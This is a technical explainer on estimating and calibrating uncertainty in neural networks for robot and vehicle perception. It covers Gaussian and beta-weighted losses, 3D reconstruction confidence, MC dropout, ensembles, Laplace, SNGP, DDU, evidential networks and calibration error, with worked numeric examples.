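For each pixel, the network outputs a score for each class and a standard deviation for each score. The software adds Gaussian noise with those standard deviations to the scores, applies the softmax, repeats this many times and averages the resulting probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability for the correct label. The method samples because no exact formula for this average is known. Sampling adds little computation because the network runs only once.

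If a pixel scores 2 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "background", the softmax without noise gives pedestrian a probability of 88%. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that noise widens or narrows the gap between the scores by 4, with equal chances. The gap is then 6 or −2, which gives pedestrian probabilities of 99.8% and 11.9%, with an average of 56%. If the pixel's label is "background", the noise cuts the loss from 2.13 to 0.82. If the label is "pedestrian", it raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.58. Here too, reporting noise lowers the average loss only where the network is often wrong.

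### What the method gained in 2017

Kendall and Gal's accuracy results are now dated, but they led many vision researchers to adopt the method. For segmentation, which means labelling every pixel, they used CamVid, a set of road scenes with 367 training images and 11 classes. They scored each network by intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. The baseline score of 67.1% rose to 67.4% with the noise output alone, 67.2% with an estimate of model ignorance alone, and 67.5% with both. On NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes with 40 classes, the baseline of 36.5% rose to 37.1%, 36.7% and 37.3%, respectively.

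For depth, the clearest gain was on Make3D, which has 400 training images with laser-scanned distances. The noise output cut the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, barely changed, going from 3.92 to 3.93. Adding the ignorance estimate raised it to 4.08. These depth networks used a variant of the loss based on absolute errors, which Kendall and Gal found worked better than squared errors.

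The gains are small, and the published tables give no margins of error. The noise maps were arguably more useful. Estimated noise was high for distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another, all places where depth networks commonly fail. Computing the maps barely increased the running time.

### When a high variance hides a poor fit

An error of 3 metres at the car window may mean that windows are unpredictable, or that the network has not yet learned to handle them. In both cases, training with the Gaussian loss raises the predicted variance, which reduces the pixel's influence. This is harmful in the second case, because it weakens the training signal that would correct the error.

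Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed how severe this problem can be. They trained a network to fit a sine curve with a height of 0.4 and noise of only 0.01. The network fitted the curve in 100,000 training steps with plain squared error, but still had not fitted it after 10 million with the Gaussian loss. Instead, it fitted one stretch of the curve well and modeled the rest as noise.

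Each pixel's influence on training is its error divided by its variance. Once each variance in the table matches its squared error, the window's influence is 3 / 9 = 0.33 and the road's is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. The road, which the network already predicts well, has six times the influence of the window, which it predicts badly, and the gap widens as the road estimate improves.

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, the *beta-weighted loss*, multiplies each pixel's loss by σ^(2β), a factor that training treats as a constant. With β = 0, this is the original loss. With β = 1, the distance estimate trains as it would under squared error, so the window's pull is 3 and the road's is 0.5. With β = 0.5, which they recommend as a starting point, both pulls are 1.

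In a simulated task where a network predicts how a robot arm will move an object, β = 0.5 cut the error from 0.00163 to 0.00096. In a simpler task with a sliding object, the network trained with the original loss had ignored the most important examples, a fraction of the data that captured physical interactions. The benefit was much less clear for depth estimation on NYUv2. The error fell only from 0.385 to 0.379, training with plain squared error did as well at 0.378, and the likelihood of the true depths under the predicted distributions got worse.

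### When the variance is too small

Large networks can have the opposite problem and report too little noise. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) describes a network with enough capacity to fit every training example exactly, including the noise. As its training errors shrink towards zero, the loss drives the reported variance towards zero too. On new images the network makes errors again, but the variance it reports stays small.

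Reweighting the loss does not fix this, because the network still learns its variance from errors on examples it has already fitted. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested the beta-weighted loss with β = 1 on a statistical problem outside perception, and the network remained overconfident. Reweighting closed less than a tenth of the gap in likelihood to the paper's own method, which fits the variance to errors on held-out data. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* also recommends using held-out data, which Nix and Weigend had already suggested for small networks.

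*HybridFlow* (Van Katwyk and Bergen, 2025) also attributes the problem to training the estimate and variance together. It first trains a separate network to model the whole distribution of answers for each input, and uses the spread of samples from that network as the noise estimate. A second network then makes the prediction. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration than with the Gaussian or beta-weighted loss on tasks including depth estimation.

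The loss constrains the variance output only on training examples, as it does softmax confidence, so none of these methods determines what the variance output will be on an input unlike the training data. Kendall and Gal found that their depth network's noise estimate did not rise on images from an unfamiliar dataset. A later section examines this experiment.

### Depth and 3D perception since 2025

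*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich, 2025) adds the Gaussian loss to Depth Anything V2, a large pretrained network that estimates depth from one photograph, and compares it with four other ways of estimating uncertainty. The paper counts a pixel as accurate if its estimated depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, and as uncertain if its reported uncertainty is above the image's median. A useless uncertainty estimate would therefore mark about half of the inaccurate pixels as uncertain. On indoor NYUv2 scenes, the largest network with the Gaussian loss marked 91% of them. It ran as fast as the unmodified network, while Monte Carlo dropout took about ten times as long.

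The results were weaker elsewhere. On aerial photographs, the smallest network flagged only 24% of its inaccurate pixels, worse than chance. Landgraf and colleagues suspect that the very large distances interfered with the loss, which they had not retuned. On household objects, the networks were trained on synthetic images and tested on real photographs, and at most half of the pixels they reported as certain were accurate. The Gaussian loss still performed best of the five methods on these images.

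Many of the leading 3D models use a close variant of this loss. *VGGT* (2025) describes a network that reconstructs a scene from a set of photographs and outputs a confidence C for every pixel. The core of its loss is C × e − α log C, where e is the size of the error and α is a constant. The successor in *VGGT-Ω* (2026) still uses this kind of loss for depth, and the driving model in *DVGT* (2025) uses it for the 3D positions it predicts.

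Researchers disagree about what C means. Bian, Xu and Gao (2026), in *Modeling Depth Ambiguity*, derive the loss from a likelihood by replacing the bell curve with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak, and setting its spread to α / C. *Trust It or Not* (2026) says the confidence in two earlier models of this family, DUSt3R and MASt3R, has no such probabilistic interpretation. VGGT's full loss also penalises errors in the slope of the depth map, and Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT*, call this full loss a heuristic. In their tests on 15 indoor scenes, discarding low-confidence points clearly improved the 3D points that VGGT predicts directly, but hardly improved those computed from its depth maps.

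Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*. They show that training is at its optimum when α / C equals the average error among training pixels with the same confidence, so on the training data C can be converted into an expected error. They then checked seven models on 13 datasets. Confidence ranked errors reasonably well, with a median correlation of 0.43 within an image. But in the median case, the typical error differed from the predicted error by a factor of 2.4. The prediction was almost always too small, and the mismatch grew with the model's confidence.

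One of the seven, StreamVGGT, was trained on another model's outputs instead of measured distances. Deng and colleagues found that its predicted errors were about right when compared with that teacher's outputs, but two to three times too small when compared with the measurements. The noise output had learned to estimate how much StreamVGGT differs from its teacher, but a robot needs to know the error relative to real distances to avoid hitting a wall. Deng and colleagues also found that a confidence output trained to the optimum on its training scenes was still overconfident on new ones, so longer training would not help.

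The assumed shape of the noise can also cause errors. The height-based estimator in the previous section put a pedestrian at 14 metres when the only possibilities were a child at 11 and an adult at 17. Bian and colleagues show that depth networks make similar errors at the edges of objects, where a pixel may belong to the foreground or the background. The networks place points in the empty space between the two, and a robot could mistake these points for obstacles. Bian and colleagues have the network output four candidate depths, each with a probability, and choose one. On one indoor dataset, this cut Depth Anything 3's average error at edges from 57 to 25 millimetres, while retraining with the old loss cut it only to 54. A bell curve can also give probability to negative distances, which are impossible. With a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres, that probability is 16%.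 *Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) therefore also tries a log-normal distribution, which allows only positive distances.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found no common benchmark for the quality of uncertainty estimates from detectors that draw 3D boxes around road users using camera and lidar (laser ranging) data. It introduces one that covers both an object's class and the position and size of its box. It also presents a correction method designed for conditions that differ from the training data.

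A moving robot can also check its noise estimate against further views of the same scene. In *UfM*, Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) noticed that when a network misjudges the depth of a chair, its depth estimate often changes as the camera moves. They added this disagreement between views to the learned noise estimate. On 100 unfamiliar indoor video sequences, the method had 24–28% lower calibration error than a deep ensemble and used 3% of the energy. It needs a static scene and a known camera position, so it would not yet work for pedestrians, and its uncertainty estimate will still be low if the network makes the same mistake from every angle.

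## How model ignorance is estimated: Bayesian networks, ensembles and single-pass methods

A learned variance can stay low on an image unlike any in the training data. To estimate model ignorance, engineers estimate how much the model's prediction would change if training had ended with different weights. In principle, averaging over the posterior distribution over weights gives this exactly.

### An average too large to compute

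A Bayesian network starts with a *prior*, p(w), which gives each set of weights a probability before training. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that those weights assign to the training labels:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) p(D | w).

The result is the posterior, and the predictive distribution averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by their posterior probability. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) gives 30 million as an example of the number of weights in a network. Trying just two values for each weight would mean running 2^30,000,000 networks, a number with about nine million digits. Choosing weights at random does not help either, because almost all sets of weights fit the data badly and the good ones lie in many separate regions.

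Practical methods therefore average a small number M of networks:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_M)].

The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the weights w₁ to w_M. The most faithful ones move through the space of weights and, given enough time, sample each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) ran one of these, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on hundreds of TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the results as a reference for judging approximations that need less computation, which often differ substantially from those results.

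### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(w), and adjusts q to resemble the posterior as closely as possible. Usually q is a separate bell curve for each weight, so training has to find a mean and a standard deviation for each one. It does so by maximising

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)).

The first term is the log-probability of the training labels, averaged over networks drawn from q. It favours narrow bell curves centred on weights that fit the data. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. It discourages narrowing the curves unless the fit improves enough to offset the penalty. Because the first term sums over training examples, its influence grows with more data, and q narrows.

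At test time, the software runs the network S times on the same image, each time with a new set of weights drawn from q. The disagreement between the S outputs is the estimate of model ignorance. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, this method requires twice the parameters, about twice the training and S passes per image.

Treating the weights as independent can make the estimated uncertainty far too small. Suppose the training data determine the sum of two weights almost exactly but leave each one uncertain, so that in the true posterior each has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.99. The closest pair of independent bell curves has standard deviations of 0.14. If the answer for a new image depends on just one of these weights, the estimated spread of that answer will be about seven times too small. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021)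 describes this underestimation as a known fault of independent curves and proposes distributions that keep some of the correlations but require more computation.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. Each training step switches off a random share of the units, so the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. Normally all the units are on when the trained network is used, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at that stage too.

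The engineer trains one network with dropout in the usual way. At test time, the software runs the same image through it T times, switching off a new random selection of units each time. The mean of the answers is the prediction, and their spread estimates model ignorance. If five passes put a pedestrian at 18, 20, 21, 23 and 28 metres, the prediction is 22 metres, with a variance of 11.6 square metres and a standard deviation of 3.4 metres. The original method adds a constant variance for data noise to the variance across passes. Kendall and Gal later replaced that constant with a variance that the network learns to output.

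Gal and Ghahramani justified the method by showing that ordinary dropout training approximately performs variational inference in a deep Gaussian process. Under the distribution q, each column of weights either keeps its trained values or becomes zero. Engineers could therefore estimate model ignorance using dropout networks they already had.

In one test, Gal and Ghahramani gradually rotated an image of the digit 1. At some angles the network labelled it a 5, and the softmax output for "5" could be very high in a single pass, but over 100 passes that output ranged across almost the whole scale from 0 to 1. They used 1,000 passes to draw some of their plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found little benefit in using more than 20 to 30 passes to label blood vessels in medical images.

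### A spread that depends on the dropout rate

The engineer sets the dropout rate, the share of units to switch off, which directly affects the spread. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that duplicating every training example leaves the spread unchanged, whereas a Bayesian posterior would narrow. Their proof assumes a fixed penalty on large weights. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation weakens that penalty as the dataset grows, so the weights could shift a little, but the dropout rate would stay the same.

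Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked through a network simple enough to solve by hand. It adds up K equal weights, each of which dropout removes with probability p. After training to predict a quantity whose average is ȳ, its dropout variance is

K p (1 − p) ȳ² / (K − Kp + p)².

This formula does not include the number of training examples or their scatter. For 500 weights and an average of 10, the variance is 0.050 at a dropout rate of 20% and 0.199 at 50%.

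Verdoja and Kyrki then trained this network separately on two sets of 3,200 values, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 10. At the 20% rate, they measured dropout variances of 0.058 and 0.076. The usual formula for the uncertainty of an average, variance divided by sample size, gives about 0.0003 for the first set and 0.03 for the second. Ignorance about the average was therefore 100 times greater for the second set, but the dropout variance was only about 30% higher.

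The factor ȳ² is also a problem for robots. A wall at 20 metres would get four times the variance of a wall at 10 metres, even if the network had learned both distances equally well. Verdoja and Kyrki saw this scaling in larger networks too, and had earlier noticed that it degraded uncertainty estimates in a practical robot application. They suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely.

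Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accepted part of the criticism and called the fixed dropout rate a "degeneracy". With a fixed rate, a network can only reduce the spread of its predictions by shrinking its weights, which eventually spoils the fit. They instead learn a rate for each layer during training. An on/off switch has no slope for training to follow, so they replace it with a number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to 0 or 1. The training objective pushes the rates towards 50%, but this push weakens with more data. In a simulated test, the learned rates fell from nearly 50% with 10 examples to between 20% and 40% with 10,000, and the estimated ignorance also fell.

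This answers the objection only for engineers who learn the rate from data. *Modeling of AUV Dynamics with Limited Resources* (2025), a study of an underwater vehicle, fixed the rate at 20%. A rate that suits one network may also be wrong for another. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), a rate of 10% worked best on the small CIFAR-10 photographs but did badly with a larger network on ImageNet, where the researchers used 5%.

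Le Folgoc and colleagues go further and call dropout "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a model with ten weights, for which dropout can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different networks. None of these was the true model, so dropout assigned it zero probability. That test is too strict, since any finite set of networks, including a deep ensemble, would almost certainly fail it. Their stronger objection is that one trained set of weights fixes all 1,024 networks, so the pattern of their disagreement comes largely from the design of dropout and would look much the same whatever the posterior's shape.

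### The Laplace approximation

To apply the Laplace approximation to a network already trained in the ordinary way, engineers measure how steeply the total training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A steep rise means the data determine the weights closely, and a shallow one means many other weight values would fit the data about as well.

For a single weight with trained value ŵ, the loss near its minimum is approximately

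L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ h (w − ŵ)²,

where h is the curvature. The method takes the posterior to be a bell curve around ŵ with variance 1/h. If h is 100, the standard deviation is 0.1. Four times as much similar data would raise h to about 400 and halve the standard deviation to 0.05. The spread therefore shrinks with data, as it should, without anyone adjusting a rate.

With many weights, h becomes a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. A network with 30 million weights would need 900 trillion entries, so engineers usually apply the method only to the last layer. A last layer that connects 512 features to ten labels has 5,120 weights, which gives a manageable matrix of about 26 million entries. At test time, the rest of the network runs once. The software then either samples several last layers, which takes little compute, or uses a formula to approximate their average prediction.

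Gillis and Trappenberg point out that this version ignores uncertainty in all the earlier layers. If those layers produce the same features for a child in a carnival costume as for a signpost, the last layer's uncertainty will be no higher for the child than for the signpost.

### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposes training several networks instead of approximating the posterior, and it recommends five. Each network starts from different random weights and is trained on the full dataset, shuffled differently. It outputs probabilities, or a mean and a variance, and its loss rewards accurate outputs, as the Gaussian loss does. At test time, all five process the image. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and their disagreement, measured by mutual information or the variance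 of the means, is the estimate of ignorance.

Other ensembles often train each member on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results this way, since a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and found that different starting weights were enough. Gillis and Trappenberg explain this by picturing the training loss as a landscape with many valleys. Networks that start in different places end up in different valleys, where they fit the training data about equally well but can disagree on new images. Variational inference, dropout and the Laplace approximation usually explore only one valley.

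An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, memory and computation of a single network, and using more than five brings diminishing returns. Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard.

However, nothing forces the networks to disagree where they have no training data. Osband and colleagues give the example of a learning agent that has never received a reward. Every network in its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. To prevent this, they add the output of a different fixed, random network to each member's output and train the member so that the sum fits the data. Where there are training data, the member learns to cancel out the random network. Elsewhere the random networks still affect the predictions, so the members disagree.

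Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, raise a more general problem. All the members learn from the same dataset, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness of training. Another dataset collected on the same roads would have produced different networks, and the ensemble does not capture that variation. To measure it, they simulated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The spread of these 200 networks was larger than the disagreement within a ten-member ensemble. The other methods they tested, including ensembles trained on resampled data, also gave estimates that were too low. They recommend treating any such estimate as a lower bound on ignorance.

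### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. They argue that Bayesian averaging assumes one set of weights is correct and averages over candidates only until the data show which one. An ensemble combines its members into a more powerful model, which can help even if no single member could represent the truth.

Wilson disagrees, arguing that a method is Bayesian if it averages over possible weights instead of choosing one set, and that the prior and Bayes' rule are secondary. Ordinary training approximates the posterior by a single point. A deep ensemble uses several points in different valleys of the loss surface. Because those networks make different predictions, each adds much more to the average than another variation on the same solution would.

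Wilson also rejects the contrast between averaging and combining. The members of a deep ensemble have the same design and are fitted to the same data. He argues that with enough data to single out one solution, they would all converge on it, as the posterior would, whereas the members of a true combination of models would remain different.

But an ensemble may be a poor approximation to the posterior. Training from random starting points does not necessarily reach valleys in the loss in proportion to their posterior probability, and the ensemble gives every member equal weight regardless of which valley it reaches. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the method lacks the formal justification of traditional Bayesian approaches.

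Several papers have tried to connect deep ensembles to Bayesian inference. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) sets out assumptions under which an ensemble approximates the posterior by points at its local peaks. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (2023), Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues derive both ensembles and Bayesian methods from a single optimisation problem over probability distributions.

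*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) argues that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging with a prior learned from the data. The learned prior is the one that makes the training labels most probable, so it puts all its weight on networks that fit those labels as well as possible. Because these networks fit equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the best possible fit is one such posterior.

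The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. A prior that puts all its weight on a single best-fitting network also meets the conditions, so ordinary training counts as exactly Bayesian too. The result therefore cannot explain why five networks are better than one. Wilson's explanation is that five different solutions cover more of the posterior than one. But if four of five networks classify an object as a pedestrian, neither argument justifies treating that as an 80% posterior probability, and the experiments of Jiménez and colleagues suggest that an ensemble misses much of the posterior.

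### Why a robot wants one pass

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. Suppose a detector needs 20 milliseconds per pass. Running a five-member ensemble one network at a time would take 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres. Thirty dropout passes would take 600 milliseconds, during which the car travels 12 metres.

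Gal and Ghahramani pointed out that the passes can run at the same time. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025), a paper on estimating how a vehicle's sensors are positioned relative to one another, proposes copying each input N times and processing the copies as one batch. This saves time only if the processor has spare capacity, and a vehicle's computer may already be processing data from several cameras.

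Ensemble members can also share most of their layers. Landgraf and colleagues included a "sub-ensemble" in their depth comparison, in which one shared network feeds several output branches that start from different random weights. Sharing saves computation but can remove the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful. BatchEnsemble, for example, stores one set of weights and gives each member only a small adjustment to it. A 2026 study by Zamyatin and colleagues, cited by Gillis and Trappenberg, found that BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical and behaved much like a single network.

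### Distance and density

Other methods measure how far a new image lies from the training data instead of measuring disagreement. They compare the images' *features*, the numbers that the network's last layer receives. An ordinary network can give very different images the same features if the difference didn't matter during training, so these methods first have to prevent that.

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) estimates uncertainty in one pass. It limits how much each layer can distort distances, so images that differ greatly should have different features. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance v grows with distance from the training features. SNGP then uses this variance to shrink the scores. For two labels, a common approximation divides the gap between the scores by √(1 + πv/8). A gap of 4 normally gives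 98% confidence, but a variance of 50 shrinks the gap to 0.88 and the confidence to 71%.

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) also constrains the features but keeps an ordinary softmax output. After training, the engineer runs the training images through the network again and fits a bell curve to the features of each class. For a new image, the entropy of the softmax output measures data noise. The density of the fitted curves at the image's features measures how familiar the image is, so a low density means high model ignorance.

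Suppose a classifier uses one feature, which averages 5 for pedestrians and 7 for cyclists, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An object that measures 6 is equally likely to be either, so the softmax output is 50%. The density there is 0.24, as high as anywhere, so the uncertainty comes from data noise in a familiar region. For an object that measures 17, the softmax output for "cyclist" is almost 100%, but the density is below 10⁻²². A system that used only the softmax output would treat the second object as the safer case.

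The network may still recognise a pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat, and it may be wrong about a familiar-looking object because the training labels were wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg add that both methods miss the uncertainty that arises when several solutions fit the data, and cite evidence that such estimates are sensitive to the network's design and training.

### Evidential networks

Evidential networks output an ignorance score directly. In the version Murat Sensoy and colleagues proposed in 2018, the network gives each of K labels a non-negative amount of *evidence*. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α₁ to α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of label probabilities. If S is the sum of these parameters, the probability of label k is α_k / S and the ignorance score is K / S.

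With evidence of 8 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for signpost, the parameters are 9, 2 and 1. The probabilities are 75%, 17% and 8%, and the ignorance score is 3/12, or 0.25. With no evidence, each label has a probability of one third and the score is 1. With evidence of 30 for every label, the probabilities are still one third each, but the score is only 0.03, which indicates data noise and very little ignorance.

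The difficulty is that the training data contain no correct value for the total evidence. Parameters of 90, 20 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 9, 2 and 1, but an ignorance score of 0.025 instead of 0.25. Sensoy and colleagues' main loss does not settle the matter by how much the network has learned. For each image it is

Σ [(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1)],

where y_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Multiplying all the parameters by ten leaves the first part unchanged and cuts the second from 0.031 to 0.003. The loss therefore always favours more evidence, even when the labels really are random.

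An additional penalty, the *regulariser*, reduces the evidence the network assigns to wrong labels. In fog, the correct label varies from image to image, so the evidence for every label is sometimes penalised. The amount of evidence the network outputs then depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, which the engineer chooses.

Jiménez and colleagues cite three theoretical analyses, published between 2022 and 2024, which found that the ignorance scores of networks trained this way are "tightly controlled by regularization" and meaningful only relative to one another. A robot might still use the scores to rank images from familiar to strange. But a rule such as "brake when ignorance exceeds 0.5" has no fixed meaning, because changing the regularization penalty would change the scores even if the training data stayed the same.

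These networks can also output high evidence for inputs far from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg describe two remedies. *Prior networks* also train on examples of unfamiliar input, which works only if those examples resemble what the robot later encounters. *Posterior networks* reduce the evidence where the density of training features is low, much as DDU does.

### Costs on robot and vehicle hardware

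The table compares the methods, with costs relative to one ordinary network. The training and running costs mostly follow Gillis and Trappenberg.

| Method | Training | Passes per image | Memory | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | About 2× | S, one per sample | About 2× | Explores one valley; often too narrow |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1× | T, often 10–30 | 1× | Spread depends on the dropout rate |
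| Last-layer Laplace | 1×, plus curvature | 1 | 1×, plus a matrix | Ignores uncertainty in earlier layers |
| Deep ensemble | M×, often 5× | M, one per network | M× | Expensive; omits variation between datasets |
| SNGP | Slightly over 1× | 1 | 1×, plus a matrix | Explores one valley; needs constrained features |
| DDU | 1×, plus curve fitting | 1 | 1×, plus a curve per class | Measures unfamiliarity, not error |
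| Evidential network | 1× | 1 | 1× | Scores depend on the regulariser |

The time per pass and how well the passes share a processor also matter. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, a five-member ensemble took about four times as long as a single dropout model. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) reports that running time grows in proportion to the number of passes and is often too long for driving. It proposes an ensemble that needs less computation for DETR, a family of object detectors.

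Dropout is the easiest method to add to an existing system. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), a work on embedded computers, notes that engineers can switch it on in an already trained network, but finds that it often underestimates model ignorance and can add significant running time.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares dropout with an ensemble, which takes more compute. The study uses uncertainty to weight a driving network's errors on recorded data and so predict how well the network will actually drive. The correlation between prediction and driving performance was 0.69 with dropout and 0.80 with an ensemble, but the paper still describes dropout as more efficient for larger models. It also tests the metric on a physical vehicle platform.

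On the smallest devices, memory can rule out an ensemble before speed becomes an issue. *TCUQ* (2025) presents a method for microcontrollers, the tiny processors inside sensors and simple machines. It compares the method with ensembles of five networks, which it lists as "out of memory" on any device where they do not fit. TCUQ runs one network once per input and estimates uncertainty from how consistent the network's outputs are over a short time. The depth method UfM similarly compares successive views of a scene.

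## Whether stated confidence matches observed error

Every method for estimating uncertainty ends in a number, such as an 80% probability that a shape is a pedestrian. One image cannot show whether that number is right, because the shape either is a pedestrian or isn't. To check that a network is *calibrated*, engineers collect many answers given at 80% confidence, see whether about 80% were correct, and repeat this at other levels. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

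P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the label the network chooses, Y is the correct label and P̂ is the stated confidence.

This condition covers only the label that the network ranks first. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes two stricter versions. *Class-wise* calibration checks the probabilities given to each label separately, and *multiclass* calibration requires the whole distribution to be jointly correct. Suppose a network calls an object a litter bin at 90% confidence. The first condition does not depend on whether "child" gets 8% or 0.1%, but a planner might have to brake at 8%.

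### Expected calibration error

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Engineers sort the answers into M bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|,

where n is the number of answers, n_m is the number in bin m, acc_m is the share of those that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
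|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 70–80% | 100 | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 1.0 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 75% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 97% | 93% | 4 points | 2.0 |

The ECE is 6%. The largest gap in any bin, which Guo and colleagues call the maximum calibration error, is 10 points. The top bin has the smallest gap, but it may be the most worrying in a robot. At 97% confidence, its 500 answers should include 15 errors, but they include 35.

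Binning can completely hide errors in stated confidence. Suppose a bin holds 100 answers at 92% confidence, all correct, and 100 answers at 98%, of which 90 are correct. The average confidence and the share correct are both 95%, so the gap is zero, although the more confident answers were wrong five times as often as stated. Small bins can show a gap even when the stated confidence is accurate. Ten answers at 95% confidence always show a gap of at least 5 points, because the share correct can be 90% or 100% but nothing in between. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore also report the *Brier score* in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* This score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the correct labels, and it needs no bins.

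Averaging over conditions can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a network reports 90% confidence on every image, and is right on 93% of 900 daytime images and 63% of 100 night images. Its overall accuracy is exactly 90%, so its ECE is zero, but its error rate at night is 37%, nearly four times the 10% implied by its confidence. Lane describes a diagram that can expose this by splitting each bin into two groups with accuracies as different as possible, though it requires the inputs' features as well as the confidences.

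Rare classes have little effect on the average. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the objects, and the network labels them at 90% confidence but is right only 40% of the time, they add at most half a percentage point to the ECE. *Query2Uncertainty*, the 3D detection benchmark, computes each measure separately for every class and then averages the results, so a rare class counts as much as cars do.

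### Distances and positions

For a quantity such as distance, engineers check *interval coverage*, which is how often the true value falls inside the predicted interval. If a network outputs a mean and a variance, engineers can use them to calculate an interval that should contain the true distance 90% of the time, or 50%, or any other percentage. For a bell curve, the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

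In Deng and colleagues' audit of 3D models, typical errors were about 2.4 times as large as predicted. If a bell curve is too narrow by that factor, its 90% interval contains the true value only 51% of the time, and its 50% interval only 22%. *Query2Uncertainty* averages the gap between stated and actual coverage over all levels from 0 to 100%. This average, called the miscalibration area, would be 0.25 for such a curve, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible.

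Coverage is also an average. If a network's intervals contain the true value for every nearby car and for 80% of distant ones, and the two are equally common, its coverage is 90%. Conformal prediction, which a later section describes, can widen intervals until they reach a chosen coverage, but in its basic form that coverage is still an average.

*The SLAM Confidence Trap* (Sansoni and Tosetti, 2025) argues that researchers seldom make such checks on robots' estimates of their own position. SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) means building a map while tracking one's place in it. Early SLAM systems computed a covariance for the robot's position, and researchers could use a chi-squared test to check whether the actual errors were as large as that covariance implied. Sansoni and Tosetti say the test became rare as the field turned to optimisation methods, and that two influential benchmarks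 released in 2012 then made trajectory error the standard measure of success. Their evidence, a reading of the literature and a count of terms in publications, supports the claim that researchers rarely check but doesn't measure how wrong the stated uncertainties are.

### Objects the detector never reports

A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a confidence. Researchers usually count a box as correct if its label is right and it overlaps the true box by at least half, measured by intersection over union. The calibration error compares confidence with *precision*, the share of reported boxes that are correct.

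*Query2Uncertainty* uses a stricter version that also takes the box's position into account. A matched box scores 1 − d/2, where d is the distance in metres between the predicted and true centres, up to 2 metres. False detections score zero. A box half a metre off scores 0.75, so a detector that gives such boxes 95% confidence counts as overconfident even though every object is real.

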